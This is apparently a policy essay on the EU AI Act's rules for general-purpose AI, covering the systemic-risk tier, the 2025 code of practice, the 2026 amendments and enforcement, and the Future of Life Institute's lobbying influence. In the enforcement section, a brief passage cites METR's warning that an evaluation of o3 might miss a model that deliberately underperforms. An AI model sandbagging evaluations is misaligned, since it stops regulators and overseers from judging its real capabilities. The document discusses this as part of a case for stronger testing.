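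The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition). A developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computation in the upper tier, based on criteria such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

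A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. If a company released the same model today, it would have to document any methods it had used to detect bias, but Article 55 would not require it to reduce the bias against Muslims that FLI had cited unless the Commission moved the model to the upper tier.

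Gstrein and colleagues find the threshold overly precise and the other criteria for systemic risk vague. They suspect that lawmakers at some point stopped working out technical details and instead gave officials the means to investigate the biggest models. But a threshold does address an objection that FLI never answered in its articles, because it keeps the heaviest duties off universities and small developers. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

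| FLI's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One broad definition based on distinct tasks | Article 3(63): a model with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Largely adopted |
| Most high-risk requirements for every developer | Article 53 for all, Article 55 for the upper tier | Weakened |
| Information for downstream companies | Articles 25 and 53 | Largely adopted |
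| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Article 55: assessment of systemic risks, upper tier only | Weakened |
| Outside assessment before sale | Developers do their own testing; the Commission may evaluate models | Refused |
| Registration in an EU database | Article 52: developers notify the Commission, which publishes a list of upper-tier models | Weakened |
| Customer checks by developers | None | Refused |
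| An independent AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission | Partly adopted |

The definition dropped FLI's phrase about tasks the system was not designed for. It also treats training on large amounts of data as an example rather than a condition. Brakel and Uuk had objected to Parliament's "broad data at scale" because developers might train future models in simulations.

For the hiring tool, the Act rejects FLI's idea of joint responsibility. Under Article 25, the firm becomes the provider if it turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool, and the original company is no longer a provider of that particular system. The original company must cooperate and share information unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. So part of the exemption FLI wanted to delete remains. It cannot release a developer from Articles 53 and 55, but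 it can leave the firm without the technical help it needs.

The firm still receives the documentation that Article 53 requires for downstream companies, unless the model is an exempt open one. The documentation covers the model's architecture, its intended tasks, and the type and origin of its training data. This improves on Article 52a, under which the firm could demand nothing. But the firm remains responsible for a high-risk system whose original training data it cannot inspect, which is what the DIGITAL SME Alliance had complained about.

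### Guidelines and a code of practice, 2025

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier, the Commission published guidelines on who must meet them. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose, as GPT-3 would, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

The guidelines also treat a firm that adapts a model as the provider of a new one if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. By the estimate above, a firm that retrained all of GPT-3 would need about 100 billion tokens to reach this threshold, or 100 million job applications at 1,000 tokens each. A small firm will almost never cross it, and if it did, its duties as a model provider would cover only its own changes. Its duties as the provider of the hiring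 tool do not depend on this calculation.

The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, describes in detail how developers can meet their duties. After failing to get outside assessment into the Act, FLI called for it in the Code, with some success. The safety chapter, which covers only upper-tier models, commits developers to having independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they searched early and found nobody qualified. This is still far from FLI's original request. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers choose their own evaluators, who cannot keep a model off the market.

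### Enforcement and the amendments of 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In March it had published draft rules for evaluating models and running enforcement cases, and FLI commented the next month. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the plan to give evaluators all the access a developer's own employees have, including to a model's weights (its parameters). He cited the testing organisation METR, which had warned that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 might not detect a model that deliberately underperformed. He also supported a power to make developers switch off any logging that could track the Commission's tests.

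Uuk made seven recommendations, including that the Commission test models both with and without their safety measures, because those measures can hide what a model is able to do. He also asked for published summaries of results, longer evaluations for riskier models, clear rules on daily or other periodic penalties, and interim measures that also cover models already on sale.

Uuk also recommended keeping complainants' names confidential by default, which would directly help the firm with the hiring tool. The firm can complain to the AI Office about the developer, but the draft did not expressly keep its name confidential. A developer that learned who had complained could raise its prices or cut off the firm's access.

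Uuk's longest recommendation concerned the independence of outside experts. He found the draft's criteria weaker than those of the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, and asked for public declarations of interests and a 12-month ban on joining a developer afterwards. Yet until August 2028, he would place no restrictions on experts based on their past employment, so someone could leave OpenAI and evaluate its model days later. His reason was that very few qualified people work outside the developers. That is plausible, but the Commission would also be setting its first precedents in those years.

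Civil society has had less of a role than FLI wanted. The Commission stopped taking applications for the Act's Advisory Forum in September 2025. Seven months later the forum still did not exist, and 35 organisations and researchers were asking for a timetable, according to FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

The same newsletter reported that talks on amending the Act had collapsed, mainly over machinery and medical devices. Lawmakers later agreed on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which was published on 24 July. It leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so developers of general-purpose models keep all their duties under them. It amends Article 56 so that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

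The changes to Article 25 matter more for the hiring tool. The help the original company must give now expressly includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The article also names AI model suppliers among those that must agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on what help they will give. Companies can now be fined for breaching these duties. But the European Union kept the exception for companies that rule out high-risk uses of their systems, so a developer can still avoid part of the new obligation by doing so in its terms.

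The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, when the duties in Article 25 also start. Until then, the developer of a new model has to document it for a firm that builds a hiring tool on it, but the firm can sell the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the firm puts the tool on the market before that date and never significantly changes its design, the requirements will not apply afterwards either. The exception is a tool intended for public authorities, for which the firm has until August 2030 to comply.

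## FLI's website, its Brussels work and the evidence of influence

FLI owns the official-sounding website artificialintelligenceact.eu, where a firm that builds a hiring tool, for example, can look up when the Act's rules will apply to it. FLI's small Brussels team has lobbied on the Act since 2021.

### The website and the newsletter

The site was online by 31 January 2022, when Brakel and Uuk listed it among FLI's work in the EU in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an internet forum. It contains analyses, news and the text of the Act. FLI later added two tools to help people apply the law: the AI Act Explorer, for searching and browsing the text, and the Compliance Checker, a questionnaire that helps companies find out which duties they may have.

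FLI discloses that it owns the site. While the law was still a proposal, FLI used its *About us* page to state that it maintained the site, give its number in the EU's register of lobbyists, and name Brakel and Uuk as contacts. FLI also lists the site as its own in the German parliament's lobby register. But someone who reaches an article of the law through a search engine may never open the *About us* page, and the site's address alone could easily mislead them.

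The site's newsletter appears every two weeks and names FLI in its first sentence. It reached its 100th issue on 20 April (The EU AI Act Newsletter, 2026) and its 115th by 24 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its author, Risto Uuk, is FLI's head of European policy and research (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*), and he also writes FLI's requests to the Commission.

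The newsletter mostly summarises other people's reporting, including views that don't suit FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from 2025, covered a watchdog's claim that large technology companies had weakened the code of practice, along with the Commission's reply that everyone had the same chance to take part. It also reported that Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who helped draft the Act, found the final version "vague". FLI's interests are easier to see in the choice of subjects, such as the issue's opening item, a €9 million tender for help in assessing systemic risks.

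FLI's website hosts the text of the AI Act, so it is useful even to people who disagree with FLI. Journalists also rely on FLI's work. TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act* used FLI's count of 130 tasks that the Commission and its AI Office still had to complete. But the site has also served FLI's advocacy. It hosted FLI's May 2022 paper on general-purpose AI, and its About page invited questions about FLI's recommendations, so people who came to read the Act could also find FLI's arguments for changing it.

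FLI gives no readership figure on the About page. It reported more than 41,000 newsletter subscribers in November 2023, but that newsletter covers all its work. Even a very large readership would be weak evidence of influence on the law, since the people who most need a searchable copy of it are those who have to comply.

### The Brussels office, its money and its allies

Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined FLI in May 2021, and FLI entered the EU's Transparency Register that June. In January 2022 he and Uuk were the whole EU team and were hiring a third person. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* quotes a later register entry in which FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees to a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. The entry lists six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff.

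Since September 2021 the register has not required non-commercial organisations to declare a lobbying budget, so it has no complete record of what groups like FLI spend on lobbying. For a rough comparison, *Byte by byte*, a 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, put the technology sector's yearly EU lobbying budget at €113 million. This is about 250 times FLI's figure for 2024, though it covers every subject the sector lobbies on.

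FLI is much richer than its Brussels office suggests. Its entry in the German register lists about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation.

FLI has funded another group that lobbied on the Act. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) shows that FLI gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, about 18% of that group's budget. Two other donors gave more, and The Future Society declares that it represents only its own interests. It met advisers to European commissioners about the Act on 6 October, 23 November and 30 November 2023, near the end of the final negotiations. Given the grant and the October 2022 letter that both groups signed, they shouldn't count as fully independent voices for duties on developers, though the grant doesn't show that FLI chose what The Future Society said in those meetings.

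Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of the Cambridge group who helped write the 2020 submission, now chairs the Act's Scientific Panel, according to Uuk. The panel's independent experts advise on general-purpose models. His appointment may affect how the Commission enforces the Act, but it came too late to affect what lawmakers wrote.

### Influence before ChatGPT

In November 2022 Politico reported that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act over the previous year. According to a version of the article in the Armenian outlet NEWS.am, Google and Microsoft were on the losing side of arguments with FLI, and most people agreed that FLI had been effective in Brussels. Zenner, who worked for the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise, but thought they were sometimes "a bit too worried about technology".

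Zenner is a good source because he worked on the Act and had no obvious reason to flatter FLI. But he praised FLI's competence without identifying a clause it had changed.

The evidence is more specific for two parts of the Act. FLI asked in 2021 for a wider ban on manipulative AI, and by late 2022 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, was pushing for one. On general-purpose AI, FLI said that an early draft by Voss contained a version of its own proposal, though this is FLI's account of its own success. However, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Voss objected when Tudorache and his co-leader, Brando Benifei, proposed in early 2023 to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. He said this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

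The order of events also fits the claim. In January 2022, just as France took over the Council presidency, FLI's team named France among the governments it had contacted. On 21 March FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told a parliamentary hearing by video link that general-purpose systems should have to meet Article 15 (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). In May France deleted the article that had excluded such systems from the Act.

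FLI may have helped to persuade the French officials, but it was not the only group trying. ALLAI had warned about the same exclusion, and the Cambridge researchers had raised the question of suppliers two years earlier. France also changed its position after 2022, and in late 2023 it was one of the three governments that opposed binding rules for foundation models.

In February 2023, three months after Politico's report, Corporate Europe Observatory came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*. It judged that the companies' "lobby blitz" had worked, because Parliament and the Council had both postponed the discussion of general-purpose AI. Each side could find support in the Council's text, which covered general-purpose systems, as FLI had wanted, but left the details for later.

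### ChatGPT and the companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's proposal, told the Taiwanese magazine Global Views Monthly that without ChatGPT the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed". If he is right, FLI's two years of submissions had very little influence.

He can't be right about the whole subject. *EU AI Act*, a set of lecture slides by Mazzini (2025), includes a timeline that dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That position included articles on general-purpose AI, which the Council's members had already discussed for a year and Parliament had debated since the summer.

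Mazzini's claim is more plausible for the chapter in its final form, which has two tiers and a computing-power threshold, neither of which was in the Council's version. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have mentioned general-purpose AI, but lawmakers might have settled for the Council's approach.

FLI was not alone in asking for more regulation after ChatGPT appeared. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) describes an April 2023 brief, with more than 50 signatories, that also called for duties on the original developers and opposed letting them avoid these with a legal disclaimer. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Hendrix that discussions about the brief had begun before ChatGPT. Its contributors included Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias and other present harms. Lawmakers could therefore have accepted the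 arguments FLI made without being influenced by FLI.

The companies had far more access than any of these groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society. The gap was wider among senior Commission officials, where 84 of 97 meetings were with industry, including ten with Google, and twelve were with civil society.

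OpenAI met with MEPs seven times. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, recalled that the company demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, then took back the threat.

Lobbying of MEPs peaked in March 2023, with 67 meetings. In the following months Parliament dropped the idea of high-risk requirements for all general-purpose systems and wrote separate duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory credits the companies with this change. Its figures show who met MEPs, but not what changed MEPs' minds, and Parliament's text stayed fairly close to FLI's articles even after the change.

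The companies did better in the final negotiations. On 13 October Microsoft asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. A few days later Google asked the negotiators to reject a special tier for such models. The final Act has that tier, so Google lost on this point. But the Act gives all other developers lighter duties, and the result is closer to what Microsoft wanted than to what FLI had asked for in July.

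*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, attributes the softening to smaller European firms. Wang finds that EU lawmakers resisted the multinational companies until June 2023 but gave way after Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany won over their own governments. Wang argues that these firms had better access and more credibility, and that their interests matched Europe's wish for its own technology. The explanation fits the joint paper from France, Germany and Italy, but Wang overstates the retreat by saying that the deal only encouraged self-regulation for most models. Article 53 binds nearly every developer.

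Mistral was also a problem for FLI's argument that duties on developers would help small European firms, because it was itself a European developer, started in spring 2023, and had 18 employees. One of its advisers, the former French digital minister Cédric O, helped organise a letter from 150 European companies complaining about the costs of the proposed rules. FLI answered the lobbying that November with a public campaign, "Save the EU AI Act".

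### The pause letter and the charge of alarmism

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had also donated to FLI.

Mazzini thinks the mood around the letter damaged the Act. In a September 2025 interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, reported in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". According to Silicon Continent, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI to an almost finished law, rather than starting a separate, careful process, because the terms of the Commission and Parliament were about to end. In his slides, Mazzini calls the rules vague and complains that they leave essential details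 to the code of practice. He now doubts that the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all.

If Mazzini is right, FLI had more influence through one alarming letter than through all its draft articles. The dates only partly support this. MEPs were already proposing duties for general-purpose AI in March 2023, so the letter can hardly have started that debate. TVBS News links the Act's systemic-risk rules to the letter and to an executive order President Biden signed on 30 October. The order came too late to explain the upper tier, which the press had reported on 17 October. The letter remains a possible cause, especially since Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned of extinction from AI in her main annual speech that September.

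The complaint about haste is fair, since the Act left many details for later. But FLI and the Cambridge researchers had raised general-purpose AI in August 2021, when lawmakers still had more than two years to work on it. Much of what critics dislike also predates ChatGPT. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon agrees with Mazzini that the EU should reconsider the Act, but finds serious problems in its basic legal concepts as well as in its rules for general-purpose models.

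Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that it also helped large companies, which gained access to senior politicians and could make voluntary promises about the distant future. The TRT World opinion piece *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* makes a similar complaint about the pause letter. The Politico report added that some people were wary of FLI's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritises such long-term risks.

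Brakel told Politico that plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot were "AI safety failures today". He said the same of the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm that maximised engagement, and added that more powerful systems might make the harm worse. In the forum session of January 2022, FLI's team had said that work on present and future dangers could go "hand in hand". FLI had also backed a statement by European Digital Rights that dealt largely with discrimination and fairness.

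FLI's submissions on the Act support this. Their main examples were AI in schools and GPT-3's bias against Muslims, and FLI's case to lawmakers relied little on extinction. The criticism fits the pause letter much better. FLI also shared Corporate Europe Observatory's own complaints about the negotiations, that developers were pushing their duties onto other companies and escaping outside checks.
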